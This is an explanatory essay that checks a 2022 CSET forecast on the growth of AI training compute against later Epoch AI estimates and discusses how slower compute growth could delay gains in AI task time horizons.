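Forecasters had predicted an end to the growth before. In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) started from a trend that OpenAI researchers had published in 2018. The computation used for the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold per year. Lohn and Musser priced this trend at Google's cloud rates and compared the cost with that of some of the most expensive projects in science.

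| Date on the trend | Cost of training the largest model | About the same as |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | – |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo program, as a share of GDP |
| June 2026 | More than $20 trillion | US GDP |

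Even if the computing power that a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the cost would have passed US GDP less than a year later, in May 2027. Lohn and Musser also calculated that by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have broken, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the computation that the trend implied.

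The prediction that the trend could not last was correct. If the trend had continued, the largest training run of July 2025 would have used about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶, a thousand times less.

Their estimate for a single model, GPT-4, was also good. They expected it to take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and to cost about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and renting its chips would have cost about $100 million.

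But growth slowed much less than the report suggested. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Lohn and Musser had expected progress to depend more on better methods and specialized applications, and they advised governments to invest in researchers rather than just outspend rivals on computing. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, an announcement for a later event, repeated that growth for the largest models was slowing and that most developers lacked talent more than compute.

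Part of the explanation is that the old trend was probably too steep. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* gives a doubling time of six months since deep learning began, rather than the old trend's 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* leaves out two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems, which used unusually large amounts of compute. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI also suggests, without much confidence, that early developers could scale up quickly on small clusters and slowed down once they needed large dedicated ones.

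Engineers also got past a technical limit on how many chips could train one model. Lohn and Musser reported doubts about whether developers could spread a model like GPT-3 over many more chips than they were already using. One of the largest models of the time had used 4,480 chips. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 on at least 40,000 chips, each of them faster.

CSET's forecast suggests that a trend will probably break if continuing it would require an impossible cost, but that this cost is poor evidence of how fast growth will be afterwards. Even if computation grows 2.5 times per year instead of 4, it still increases almost a hundredfold in five years.

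The end of the 2022 trend was also easier to date than the end of today's. At elevenfold growth per year, a tenfold error in estimating the available money or chips moves the date by only about a year. Training costs now grow about 2.4 times per year, so the same error moves the date by more than two and a half years.

### What slower growth would do to AI abilities

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, if compute grows more slowly, AI's time horizon grows proportionally more slowly. The two have grown at nearly the same rate, so the time horizon should double about as often as compute does.

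| Growth of a lab's research compute | Where the rate comes from | Time horizon doubles every | Tenfold increase takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times per year | Trend up to 2025 | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 2.5 times per year | World additions of chip capacity | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 2.2 times per year | Nesov's 2026 projection for 2028–2031 | 10–11 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.4 times per year | Budgets stop growing | 25 months | 6.8 years |

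If the labs merely stop growing faster than the industry, the effect is moderate. If budgets stop growing, AI progress becomes several times slower.

Whitfill and colleagues forecast a shorter delay for easier tasks. They project that AI will complete week-long tasks at 50% reliability about two years late, compared with four years late for month-long tasks.

They also tested how much their assumptions matter. The main version leaves out research staff. With a growing research staff included, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The assumption about returns to computation matters much more. If those returns diminish as models get larger, as the data weakly suggest, the ability to do week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

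Slower compute growth would also take a while to affect AI, because labs need time to learn how to use the chips they already have. The model assumes the effect is immediate. A commenter on Nesov's 2025 post guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

Better methods could make up for some of the lost compute, but Lohn and Musser doubted that they could make up for all of it. Between 2012 and 2018, better methods cut the computation needed for one image-recognition task by a factor of 25, or about 1.7 per year, while the computation used by the largest models grew 300,000-fold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods now cut the computation needed by a factor of about 3.5 per year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

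METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicts a smaller effect, with limits on compute slowing growth "somewhat" and more investment in methods making up part of the loss. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once the time horizon reaches tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to month-long tasks.
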